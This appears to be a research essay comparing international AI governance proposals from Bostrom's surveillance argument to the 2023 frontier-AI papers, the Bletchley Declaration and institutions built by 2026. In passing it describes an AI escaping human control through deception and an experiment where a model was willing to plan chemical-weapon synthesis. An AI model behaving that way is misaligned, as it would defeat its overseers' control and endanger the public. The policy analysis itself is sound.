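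Persuading people to be less destructive would help only a little. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause a disaster. Suppose the number is between one and a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then averts disaster only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one, which has a probability of log₁₀ 2 divided by 6, or about 5 per cent. Bostrom similarly estimates a reduction in risk of 5 or 10 per cent. He thinks that stopping all technological progress is unrealistic, that secrets eventually leak or other people rediscover them, and that punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

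The remaining option is to catch attackers before they act. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output.

If one attacker anywhere can start a pandemic that kills billions, one country that refuses to monitor its citizens endangers all the others, so some authority must be able to make every state comply. The argument leads from misuse by individuals to global governance without relying on AGI. Bostrom does not design an institution, and under his hypothesis a single dominant superpower could enforce compliance instead.

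AI has only a small part in Bostrom's argument. It would run the surveillance, it appears among the technologies that might give states a reason to strike first, and a note describes a race to build superintelligence. His main worry is biology. As a partial measure, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that people do not need their own DNA synthesis machines. Shevlane later recommended a similar arrangement for AI models, called structured access.

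The main objection is that total surveillance and world government could themselves be catastrophic. Total surveillance would help a dictator crush rebellion or a majority suppress unpopular ways of life. If a world government fell under the control of a bad ideology, no other country would be left to show that a better way existed. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of the paper, Hanson (2018) also doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

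Bostrom accepts that these dangers are serious. He argues that the hypothesis gives one reason for surveillance, to be weighed against others, and does not claim that surveillance would be worth it overall. Waiting for a clear threat may not work, because a surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might last only hours. Governments could build the system and leave it mostly unused. They could also design it to require approval from several independent parties and to show officials only the information they needed. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one that a frightened government would build in a crisis.

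Bostrom's point about timing is persuasive if a black ball is likely. The proposed safeguards are less convincing, because they would have to hold during an emergency that gave officials a reason to remove them. A government could also use the system against its opponents long before any black ball appeared.

### The earlier proposals compared

| Text or process | Threat | Kind of AI | Instruments | Level |
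|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chidambaram, 2017 | Social and economic disruption | All applications | One regulator | International |
| Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018 | An arms race, with misuse and accidents | AGI | Treaty, joint project, watchdog | International |
| Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2018, revised 2020 | Bias, loss of privacy, autonomous weapons, an AI race | AI in general | Policy forum and standards | International, supporting national regulators |
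| Expert panels: France and Canada, Mialhe, Kemp and others | No single threat in LawAI's account | AI in general | Scientific assessments | International |
| Talks on autonomous weapons, from 2016 | Attacks without human control | Narrow military systems | Possible rules or a ban | International |
| Bostrom, 2019 | Misuse by individuals, also structural risks and accidents | Any technology, with AI as one example | Surveillance and global governance | National and international |
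| Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021 | Misuse, accidents and an arms race | Powerful future AI | Historical lessons, no new body | International |
| Chesterman, 2021 | Autonomous weapons, uncontrollable or untraceable AI | Narrow systems and AGI | Agency, red lines, emergency reporting | International, with states as enforcers |

None of these texts combined misuse, general-purpose models and a new international institution. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy addressed misuse and proposed an institution, but they were the only ones to build their whole case around AGI. Chesterman also proposed an institution and was concerned with deliberate harm, but focused mainly on weapons and uncontrollable systems. The 2018 report on malicious use and the propaganda study that grew out of a 2021 workshop were both about misuse, but neither proposed an international institution. These texts are a selection of the earlier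 literature, so a less well-known paper may have combined all three.

A lack of capable models does not fully explain the gap, since Chesterman's paper is dated April 2021, ten months after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. More likely, the misuse people then saw in language models, such as spam and propaganda, seemed to be a matter for companies and social media platforms. OpenAI could cut off a customer who broke its rules, but no company could stop an army from deploying autonomous weapons.

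## What the 2023 proposals asked for and which dangers they named

Several proposals from 2023 cited misuse, covered general-purpose models and called for a new international institution. None of the earlier proposals had done all three. Most gave misuse as a reason alongside accidents, loss of control and competition between states. AGI-centred proposals also kept appearing, and one of them called for the strictest controls of any proposal.

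### Four institutions for advanced AI

In July 2023 Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors published *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a paper about AI systems that are "highly capable and general purpose". They wanted to spread the benefits of AI to countries that could not afford to develop it, and to manage dangers that cross borders.

They named misuse first among the dangers. AI could already reinvent dangerous chemicals, and they feared that malicious people anywhere might turn such scientific abilities into weapons. They also expected AI to help attackers search software for flaws, write malware that keeps changing its form, and spread more sophisticated disinformation. Accidents came next. It is hard to build a system that behaves as intended in unfamiliar circumstances, and people will be tempted to use more capable systems where a failure would do more harm.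 Finally, a government that hopes to gain from AI may hesitate to regulate its own companies.

Ho and colleagues listed eight tasks that might need international effort and grouped them into four possible institutions.

| Institution | Work | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess opportunities and risks, and build agreement among experts | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little existing research, and political pressure on the experts |
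| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do | International Civil Aviation Organization, International Atomic Energy Agency | Keeping up with the technology, and persuading states to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share access to it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries | Spreading dangerous capabilities along with useful ones |
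| AI Safety Project | Research ways to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse | The physics laboratory CERN | Getting access to companies' models, and drawing researchers away from those companies |

Misuse is relevant to all four, and it creates a dilemma for the Collaborative. Its models could help repair software in power grids or detect disinformation campaigns. But a model good enough to defend against dangerous AI would be dangerous if someone stole it. Ho and colleagues suggested that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends.

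The proposals linked each danger to different measures. Common safety standards would address misuse and accidents. Tighter control over chips and other inputs might become necessary later, if many more people could afford to train dangerous models. The proposals cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs 100 million dollars to train would cost 1 million dollars four years later.

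Ho and colleagues were more confident that monitoring and control over inputs would help with rivalry between states than that these measures would make development and use safer. So their case for the most intrusive international powers rests more on structural risk than on misuse. They were tentative about the whole scheme and did not claim to have found the best way to divide up the work.

### Certifying countries and restricting trade

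*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to enforce international standards. States would create an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would need laws that met minimum standards and the ability to enforce them. Each country's own regulator would oversee its companies, which would make it harder for foreign inspectors to learn the companies' secrets. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf.

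Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones. They could also refuse to sell uncertified countries advanced chips and models. Aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and checks whether countries meet them, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that does not.

A government has to weigh losing this trade against what it would gain from lax rules. Suppose a country exports products involving AI worth *E* a year, certified countries buy a share *s* of them, and lax rules would bring in an extra *b*. The country does better by joining if *s* × *E* is greater than *b*. If *E* is 10 billion dollars and *b* is 2 billion, to use invented figures, it should join once certified countries buy more than a fifth of those exports. The scheme therefore depends on a few large markets joining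 early, and it could fail if they left.

Trager and colleagues suggested making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would prefer that others bear the cost. Under this rule, governments would punish violators by default and would have to change their own laws to avoid doing so. But states would need more political will to launch this version, and the departure of an important member might reduce it to the weaker version without this condition.

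The standards could require three kinds of licence. The first would be for developing and releasing any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, such as 10²⁴ operations. The second would be for the companies that trained such models, and would depend on their security and record. The third would be for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

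By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The suggested threshold is roughly three times that, low enough to cover many models more advanced than GPT-3.

Misuse is one of the main reasons for international action on AI. Trager and colleagues pointed out that someone could release a chemical or biological agent far from where an AI system designed it, and that propaganda and spear phishing can target people in any country. They also noted that software cannot reliably tell misuse from legitimate use, since a security firm and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in a program. This makes it harder to rely only on rules about use, which is a reason to regulate who builds powerful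 models and how they secure them.

Trager and colleagues' scheme leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services. They thought companies led the field, the serious risks would probably appear first in civilian AI, and arms control would take longer. The exclusion makes agreement easier, but it also exempts some of the most dangerous potential misusers. Brundage and colleagues had pointed out in 2018 that the attacker in political cases is often a government.

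### Licensing frontier models at home

*International Governance of Civilian AI* relies on national regulators, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described what those regulators might do. It used "frontier AI" for very capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety, through either misuse or accident.

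Their examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing tailored disinformation with little instruction, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. The first three are misuse and the last is loss of control. They saw early signs of the weapons danger in an experiment that gave a language model access to the internet and an automated laboratory. In some cases the model was willing to plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons.

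The word "could" matters in the definition because Anderljung and colleagues did not think that the models of mid-2023 posed severe risks of this kind, but thought regulators should assume that the next generation might. They were concerned about misuse and accidents involving models that companies might release within a year or two, rather than present-day crime or a distant AGI.

The 2023 proposals gave three reasons for treating advanced AI models differently from other software. Dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly, even after release. Developers struggle to stop people from misusing a model once it is widely available. Models can also spread quickly, which lets people get around the original developer's safeguards.

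Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to help set safety standards, require developers to share information, and make sure developers followed the rules. Before releasing a model, a developer would test whether it had dangerous capabilities and whether people could control it, and have outside experts examine it. The results would determine whether the developer released the model freely, released it with safeguards, or held it back. The developer would repeat the assessment if people later found new capabilities or ways to enhance the model.

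The 2023 proposals expressed doubt that voluntary measures would be enough. They suggested that a regulator might need the power to punish companies, or to license the release and perhaps even the development of frontier models. They also acknowledged that overly strict rules could hold back innovation.

The definition excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones, so the drug-discovery software that proposed VX in 2022 would not count as frontier AI, although Anderljung and colleagues cited that experiment as a sign of emerging danger. They argued that someone who builds a model to find poisons can foresee the harm, so existing laws should already cover it, and governments should urgently fill any gaps. That argument works for a developer who intends harm, but less well when a company builds a useful tool and someone else reverses its scoring function.

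### The origin of "frontier AI"

The term "frontier AI" is older than the definition. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the phrase, traces its use in the press to 2018. In March that year, China Daily reported that a Chinese minister wanted to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest academic article it found, from 2019, was by Chinese researchers writing about medicine. In these uses, "frontier" meant only new or advanced. A 2022 definition quoted in a United Nations University paper likewise refers to the cutting edge of AI "in a given era" without mentioning danger.

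In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* made danger part of the definition of frontier AI. Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose definition covered models that exceed "the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and adopted a definition close to the one in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

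Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on responsible innovation, complained that OpenAI had coined the term and that the government had let industry set the agenda. OpenAI did not invent the phrase, since Making Science Public found earlier uses. But several OpenAI employees helped write the paper that gave it its later meaning, so Stilgoe's complaint about industry influence has more support than his claim that OpenAI coined the term.

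Critics also objected to what the term left out. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that excluded existing models from regulation. This is a fair criticism of the industry forum's definition, under which a model on sale today may never qualify. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) objects to the metaphor itself, on the grounds that Americans have long used the idea of a frontier to justify land grabs and exploitation.

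### Proposals centred on superintelligence

Two months before *Frontier AI Regulation*, three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a plan much more centred on AGI. It concerns future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The three thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies.

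OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" proposed that the leading developers coordinate, either by joining a project set up by governments or by agreeing to limit how fast capabilities grew each year. It argued that the world would probably eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how developers released their systems. Companies could begin by adopting some of these measures voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them.

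The three wanted this body to concentrate on existential risk, and they did not want licences or audits for less capable models. They described the risks of existing AI as "commensurate with other Internet technologies". OpenAI had a commercial interest in that judgment because it was selling such systems. The proposal is also the clearest evidence against the idea that AI governance as a whole turned to misuse in 2023, since the company whose chatbot prompted the wave of proposals left present-day misuse out of its plan for an international agency.

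In October, Miotti and Wasil (2023) went further in *Taking control*. They proposed that governments create a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), the only organisation in the world allowed to develop AGI. It would work in a secure facility, study how to control powerful systems, and maintain a "kill switch" that let governments halt training or withdraw a model in an emergency, which governments would rehearse using.

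MAGIC would also enforce limits on computing power. Nobody else could train a model above an upper threshold, which Miotti and Wasil recommended setting at 10²⁴ operations, about the amount they attributed to ChatGPT. Between that and a lower threshold, a developer would have to show that its model was safe. Below the lower threshold, developers could carry on as before. Trager and colleagues would have required a licence starting at the same 10²⁴ operations, so they would have licensed models that Miotti and Wasil would have banned outside MAGIC.

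Miotti and Wasil criticised the voluntary policies under which companies test for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards when they find them. Such tests can show that a model is dangerous, but passing them does not show that it is safe, because nobody has a complete list of dangerous capabilities or scenarios to test for. This is a serious objection to relying on evaluations, including those that Anderljung and colleagues recommended. Miotti and Wasil wanted developers to have to prove that their systems were safe, as in nuclear power. But they also wrote that nobody knew how to control AGI. If so, no developer could have met their standard for the most advanced systems, and the requirement would have effectively banned them.

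The 2023 proposals mention misuse only in passing. They cite Dario Amodei's warning about biological attacks as evidence that extinction risks might arrive soon, not as a separate reason for governing AI.

### The United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave misuse more weight than anyone else discussed here. On 18 July 2023, he told the Security Council's first debate on AI, which Britain had convened, that malicious use of AI by terrorists, criminals or states could cause "horrific levels of death and destruction" (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). He said AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping operations, and he feared that generative AI would spread disinformation and hate speech on a vast scale.

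He then turned to malfunctions and to AI's links with nuclear weapons, biotechnology and robotics. He mentioned existential risk last, as a warning from AI's creators. The speech also went well beyond general-purpose models. He wanted states to negotiate by 2026 a binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control.

Guterres welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body and named three existing bodies it could be modeled on: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Their powers range from inspecting nuclear sites to assessing research. He left the choice open and announced an advisory board that would report on the options. He also said that copying arms control would be difficult because powerful AI models were already public, AI tools leave little trace when they cross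 borders, and companies play an unusually large part in developing the technology.

Two months later, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) advised that board in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a United Nations University paper. They listed ten challenges in governing foundation models. The fourth was misuse, with artificial pandemics, autonomous weapons and disinformation as examples. Others included models whose workings nobody understands, developers' ambition to build superintelligent agents, and the dominance of a few American companies. Their first recommendation was to concentrate on keeping AI under human control, starting at the research stage.

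They doubted that the UN could act as a technical regulator, because those companies had most of the expertise and computing power. They wanted it to build agreement on norms, give poorer countries a voice and bring developers' safety plans under international scrutiny while governments developed the skills to regulate. This is less ambitious than certification or a compute cap, but it relies on things the UN can already do.

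### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* identified two main categories of risk for the Bletchley Park meeting. One was misuse, such as AI helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to act in line with their intentions.

On the first day of the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It refers to risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they thought frontier AI might amplify disinformation. They recognised the potential for catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". They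 also said that bias, privacy and fairness needed attention, though the agenda they agreed on was for frontier AI.

Their definition of the frontier is broader than those from July. It covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the time, so it includes some existing products and partly addresses Strait's criticism. It also includes "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, which could cover software like the drug-discovery software of 2022.

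The commitments were modest, and nobody had to submit to inspections or limit training. Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ between countries. They encouraged companies to be open about how they measured and limited dangerous capabilities. They also supported an international network of research on frontier AI safety and planned to meet again in 2024.

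Participants also discussed openly available models. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) records the concern that a developer cannot withdraw such a model once others have copies, which is a particular problem if people can misuse it. But participants saw benefits in openness and did not settle the question.

CSIS thought the summit brought long-term risks to the forefront. That is compatible with the summit's emphasis on misuse, because officials worried most about attacks that future models might make possible.

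### The 2023 texts compared

The table applies the same four questions as before, and adds the compute-cap treaty proposed in November 2023.

| Text, with month in 2023 | Threat | Kind of AI | Instruments | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | Existential risk | Superintelligence | Inspections, audits, limits on growth in capability | International, with voluntary and national steps first |
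| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Misuse and accidents | Frontier models | Evaluations, reporting, possible licences | National |
| Ho and colleagues, July | Misuse, accidents and rivalry between states | Advanced general-purpose models | Four institutions | International |
| Guterres, July | Misuse above all, also malfunctions and existential risk | AI in general, especially generative AI | New UN body, ban on some autonomous weapons | International |
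| Trager and colleagues, August | Misuse, accidents and competition | Civilian frontier models | Certification, trade restrictions, licences | International, with national regulators |
| Hausenloy and Dennis, September | Loss of control, misuse and concentrated power | Foundation models | Norms, consultation, scrutiny of companies | International |
| Miotti and Wasil, October | Extinction | AGI | Single AGI project, compute cap, proof of safety | International |
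| Bletchley Declaration, November | Misuse and loss of control | Frontier models and some narrow ones | Shared research, national policies | National and international |
| Compute-cap treaty, November | Uncontrolled AI, also misuse | AGI and beyond | Compute cap | International |

Three of the nine texts put AGI or superintelligence first: OpenAI's plan, *Taking control* and the treaty. Five combine misuse with other dangers and make neither AGI nor misuse the main reason. Only Guterres's speech gives misuse the greatest weight.

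None of the nine texts treats misuse as the only danger. Four of them, including the Bletchley Declaration, mention misuse before accidents or loss of control. Counting by order alone would give more support to the idea of a shift toward misuse, but word order is weak evidence of priorities.

The sample is also so small that moving a single text to another group changes the shares by 11 percentage points. It consists of prominent texts, not a random selection from everything published that year. The texts are not independent either, since Lewis Ho and Robert Trager both helped write three of the five that combine dangers. The table shows that both kinds of proposal existed in 2023, but it is not reliable evidence of which was more common.

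### Objections and the proposers' replies

Ho and colleagues raised several of the main objections to the governance organisation they proposed. One was that international bodies usually set standards slowly, especially when many governments and companies take part, while AI changes quickly. They suggested that the organisation could work with faster groups of experts, and that a few leading states could deal with urgent risks first. Trager and colleagues suggested that governments agree on the structure of their proposed organisation within six months of a global summit and develop the standards separately.

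Starting with a small group may make countries that had no part in writing the rules less willing to join later. China is the hardest case because it is one of the leading developers of AI. A group of like-minded Western states could act quickly but would leave out one of the countries whose participation matters most.

States with weak incentives may also decline to join, or may join and secretly break the rules. Ho and colleagues argued that membership could bring access to advanced AI or computing power. They added that many states follow international rules against money laundering without being full members of the body that sets them, because they think the rules serve their interests. Trager and colleagues relied on trade restrictions, citing research showing that treaties with a trade component are more likely to have their intended effects.

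Both groups thought monitoring might be feasible because training an advanced model takes many chips. This approach suits the development of models better than their misuse, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. An inspector who can detect a large training run may still have no way to notice a criminal using a stolen copy.

The scope of the rules is also unclear. Billions of people already use AI, and Ho and colleagues observed that the previous year's frontier models were now outdated and widely available. A regulator will burden harmless products if it covers too much and miss dangerous older models if it covers only the newest. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained using more than about 10²⁶ operations, roughly 300 times as many as GPT-3, and refining the definition as evidence accumulated. They wanted other policies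 to deal with current systems urgently.

This reply is reasonable for weapons, if only the most capable models can give much help with them. It is weaker for the misuse that researchers had studied before 2023, because GPT-3 could already write persuasive propaganda and a fraudster does not need the best model. The more a proposal relies on a high compute threshold, the less it can do about these kinds of misuse.

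### What governments and companies had built by December 2026

Governments have mostly built bodies that study and test AI. They have not created a global compute cap, a single international AGI project or an organisation that certifies countries.

Britain launched the first AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. According to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament, its purpose is to build the government's ability to test AI and research its safety, in partnership with other countries. The United States set up its own institute, and in 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes in its references. An international network of these institutes, with ten founding members including the European Union, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network resembles part of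 the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues imagined, but national institutes still do the work, and the network cannot make anyone follow its advice.

Misuse has become more prominent in this work. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave priority to the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name that year. Tests for dangerous capabilities can also reveal accident risks, and the British institute continued to study loss of control.

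The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which began as the "State of the Science" report that Britain asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Both divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks, such as disruption to jobs. The report resembles the assessments that Ho and colleagues wanted from a Commission on Frontier AI, but it does not recommend particular policies.

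The UN took longer. Guterres's advisory board recommended an international scientific panel in its final report in September 2024, and the General Assembly created one in August 2025, along with a regular dialogue between governments on AI governance. The UN has so far followed the model with the least power over states of the three Guterres mentioned in 2023. The panel's 40 experts are to assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects in reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. Ho and colleagues had recommended the same restriction, which comes from the climate panel. Misuse falls within the panel's remit but is not its main purpose.

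The White House accord of September 2026 is a national measure. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed outside scrutiny, among other measures, but the companies' commitments are voluntary, and Anderljung and colleagues doubted that voluntary measures would be enough.

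The accord's full title refers to "Super Intelligence", a term the administration uses for all AI, not only AGI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026. None of the steps Reuters described is specific to AGI or misuse. An auditor could check a company's defences against both, and how much attention misuse receives will depend partly on the standards due in January.

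## Tracing the 2023 proposals back to earlier work

The 2023 proposals resemble earlier misuse research, but two groups facing the same technology could independently think of inspecting data centres, for example. Citations in the later texts and people who worked on both are better evidence than similarity that the proposals drew on the earlier work. The dates of early drafts also matter, because work on at least one of the main papers seems to have begun before ChatGPT was released.

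### Shared authors

Four people who worked on the 2018 report on malicious use also helped write proposals in 2023. Miles Brundage, who led the report, co-wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI* and *Frontier AI Regulation*, both published that July. Allan Dafoe co-wrote the first, and Shahar Avin co-wrote the second. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, helped Trager and colleagues write their plan to certify countries.

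The 2023 proposals have other links to earlier misuse research. Sarah Kreps, who had tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories, helped write the certification plan. Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the 2009 AAAI panel, co-authored *Frontier AI Regulation*. Anderljung and colleagues also thank six of the 2018 report's authors besides Brundage and Avin in that paper's acknowledgements, including Jack Clark and Helen Toner.

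These names show that the 2023 groups knew the earlier work, but they are weaker evidence that it shaped the proposals. The three 2023 papers have 39 authors in total, only four of whom signed the 2018 report. Those four don't seem to have led the writing. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists six main contributors first and then 18 others in alphabetical order, including Avin and Brundage. According to a note in the paper, people could be listed for giving feedback or attending a workshop on the draft, and listed authors need not agree with everything in it. The paper on institutions lists Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager first and the rest in alphabetical order, which suggests that those three did most of the work.

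The three 2023 papers have more in common with one another. Five people co-wrote both July papers, and Ho and Trager co-wrote all three. The papers are therefore closer to the work of one group than to three independent signs that misuse research had spread.

Papers in a small field also often share authors, whatever their ideas. Roman Yampolskiy co-wrote the 2018 report and, in the same month, published the plan for a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" with Ramamoorthy. Counting shared authors would link the 2018 report as closely to that treaty plan, the most AGI-centred proposal of its time, as to the 2023 certification plan.

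The AGI-centred texts of 2023 look different by this measure. None of the three OpenAI leaders who wrote about governing superintelligence signed the 2018 report, and neither did Miotti or Wasil. This is consistent with the idea that people with a background in misuse research wrote proposals that combined several dangers, while others wrote those about AGI. But the division was not sharp, since Brundage worked at OpenAI when its leaders published their plan.

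### What the 2023 texts cite

A fourth text, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), proposes a way for governments to check whether anyone is breaking rules on training large models. Shavit also signed *Frontier AI Regulation*, and he thanks Brundage, Avin and Toner for their advice. All four texts cite earlier misuse research, but for different points.

| 2023 text | Use of the 2018 report | Use of the 2022 drug-discovery experiment | Use of language-model research |
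|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, March | More capable models bring greater danger of misuse | Some models may be too dangerous to build | Society benefits when developers publish many kinds of model |
| Ho and colleagues, July | None | AI can already reinvent dangerous chemicals | Disinformation, and access to models for safety researchers |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | None | AI is starting to show abilities that could help people make weapons | Disinformation, and ways to release powerful models |
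| Trager and colleagues, August | People can misuse AI for disinformation, cyberattacks and scams | Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and weapons have effects across borders | Disinformation |

Neither July paper cites the 2018 report, even though Brundage, its lead author, helped write both papers. A missing citation therefore cannot show that a text developed independently. A more likely reason for the omission is that better evidence had become available. The 2018 report offered forecasts, but by 2023 writers could cite an experiment showing that AI could help with chemical weapons, and tests of GPT-3 for propaganda.

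The 2023 proposals that cite the 2018 report make little use of it. Trager and colleagues add it to a footnote with the words "See also", after the propaganda study of January 2023 and a news story about voice-cloning scams. Shavit cites it once, for the general point that misuse grows more dangerous as models improve, and like Trager and colleagues does not credit it with a policy idea.

The drug-discovery experiment appears in all four texts, more than any other piece of misuse evidence. Each text uses it to support a somewhat different claim, and some of those claims go beyond what it showed. Trager and colleagues cite it as evidence that dangerous abilities can surprise a model's creators. But Urbina and Ekins had deliberately reversed the scoring function, so their program did what they told it to do. That is a different problem from a general-purpose model turning out to have an ability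 nobody looked for.

Anderljung and colleagues draw more clearly on the 2019 essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, which they cite when defining frontier AI for the idea that severe harm can result from "intentional misuse or accident". Ho and colleagues do not cite the essay, but the dangers they name (misuse, accidents and rivalry between states) closely match its three categories, and Dafoe co-wrote both works. Together, the similar ideas and shared author make a fairly strong case that Ho and colleagues also drew on the essay.

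Ho and colleagues drew on a different literature for the institutions they proposed. For the expert commission, they cite Nicolas Miailhe's 2018 proposal, and for a body that would hold dangerous technology, they cite Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the Baruch Plan. The paper therefore draws on at least two lines of earlier work. Misuse research supplied part of the reason to act, and work on international organisations supplied the institutions that would act. Few people had combined the two before 2023.

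Citation tracing does not work on official texts such as Guterres's speech and the Bletchley Declaration, because they have no reference lists. Any evidence that earlier research influenced these texts would have to come from drafts or from officials' accounts of who advised them.

### Instruments with earlier versions

Most of the instruments proposed in 2023 have a recognisable earlier version, often in the 2018 report's appendix of ideas for further research.

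| Instrument | Earlier version | What changed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute monitoring | A public or semi-public database of the world's computing power (2018 report) | A register of AI chips with unique identity numbers, and a method for checking single training runs |
| Controlled access | Central access licensing (2018 report), then OpenAI's GPT-3 service (2020) | A way for outside safety researchers to study models without being able to copy them |
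| Red-teaming | A practice from computer security that the 2018 report recommended for AI | Part of a wider examination by outside experts before release |
| Risk assessment before release | Pre-publication risk assessment (2018 report), then GPT-2 (2019) | A standard that a regulator could enforce |
| Inspection | Random inspections within a vetted group of laboratories (2018 report), and a global watchdog for AGI projects (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) | Possible international inspection of large data centres |

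Controlled access is the easiest idea to trace. Brundage and colleagues outlined it in 2018, OpenAI put it into practice with GPT-3, Shevlane developed a theory of it in *Structured Access*, and both July papers cite Shevlane. Its purpose changed over time. In 2018 the aim was to keep a capability away from attackers, whereas Ho and colleagues cite Shevlane because companies might refuse to let an international safety project study their models for fear that someone would copy them. They suggest that researchers could do some tests through an online service but would need access to a model's weights to study how it works internally.

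Risk assessment also has a well-documented history. Anderljung and colleagues cite the 2022 recommendations by OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs among the company practices that legal standards could build on. The content of the assessment changed less than who could require it. OpenAI had assessed GPT-2 voluntarily.

OpenAI's 2019 advice that governments monitor AI capabilities more systematically is similarly connected to the 2023 demand that regulators have more information about AI development. Clark was OpenAI's policy director when it gave that advice. In 2021 he and Jess Whittlestone wrote *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Whittlestone was later one of the six main contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which cites their paper. The evidence for this connection is better than for any of the links to the 2018 report, because it includes a shared contributor, a similar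 idea and a citation.

The inclusion of inspection in a 2023 proposal is weak evidence that the proposal drew on earlier AI misuse research, because the idea of inspection is much older than AI governance. Anyone who compared AI with nuclear technology would soon think of inspectors. Red-teaming is also weak evidence, since people could have borrowed it from computer security without reading anything about AI misuse.

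### Checking large training runs

Compute monitoring developed more than any other instrument between 2018 and 2023. The 2018 report only raised the possibility of auditing chips and tracking computing power, while Shavit worked out how such checks might operate.

A data centre looks the same from outside whether its owner is training a medical model or one for cyberattacks. Only the code and the data differ, and a company or a state will not want to show these to a rival. Shavit therefore looked for evidence that inspectors could check without seeing either. He assumed that the owner might cheat, but only if it expected not to be caught.

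Under the scheme, each chip's firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The chip's owner would also have to keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, match each snapshot to a transcript, and check that the training it described would have produced those weights. A snapshot without a valid transcript would suggest a hidden run. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build a secret stockpile.

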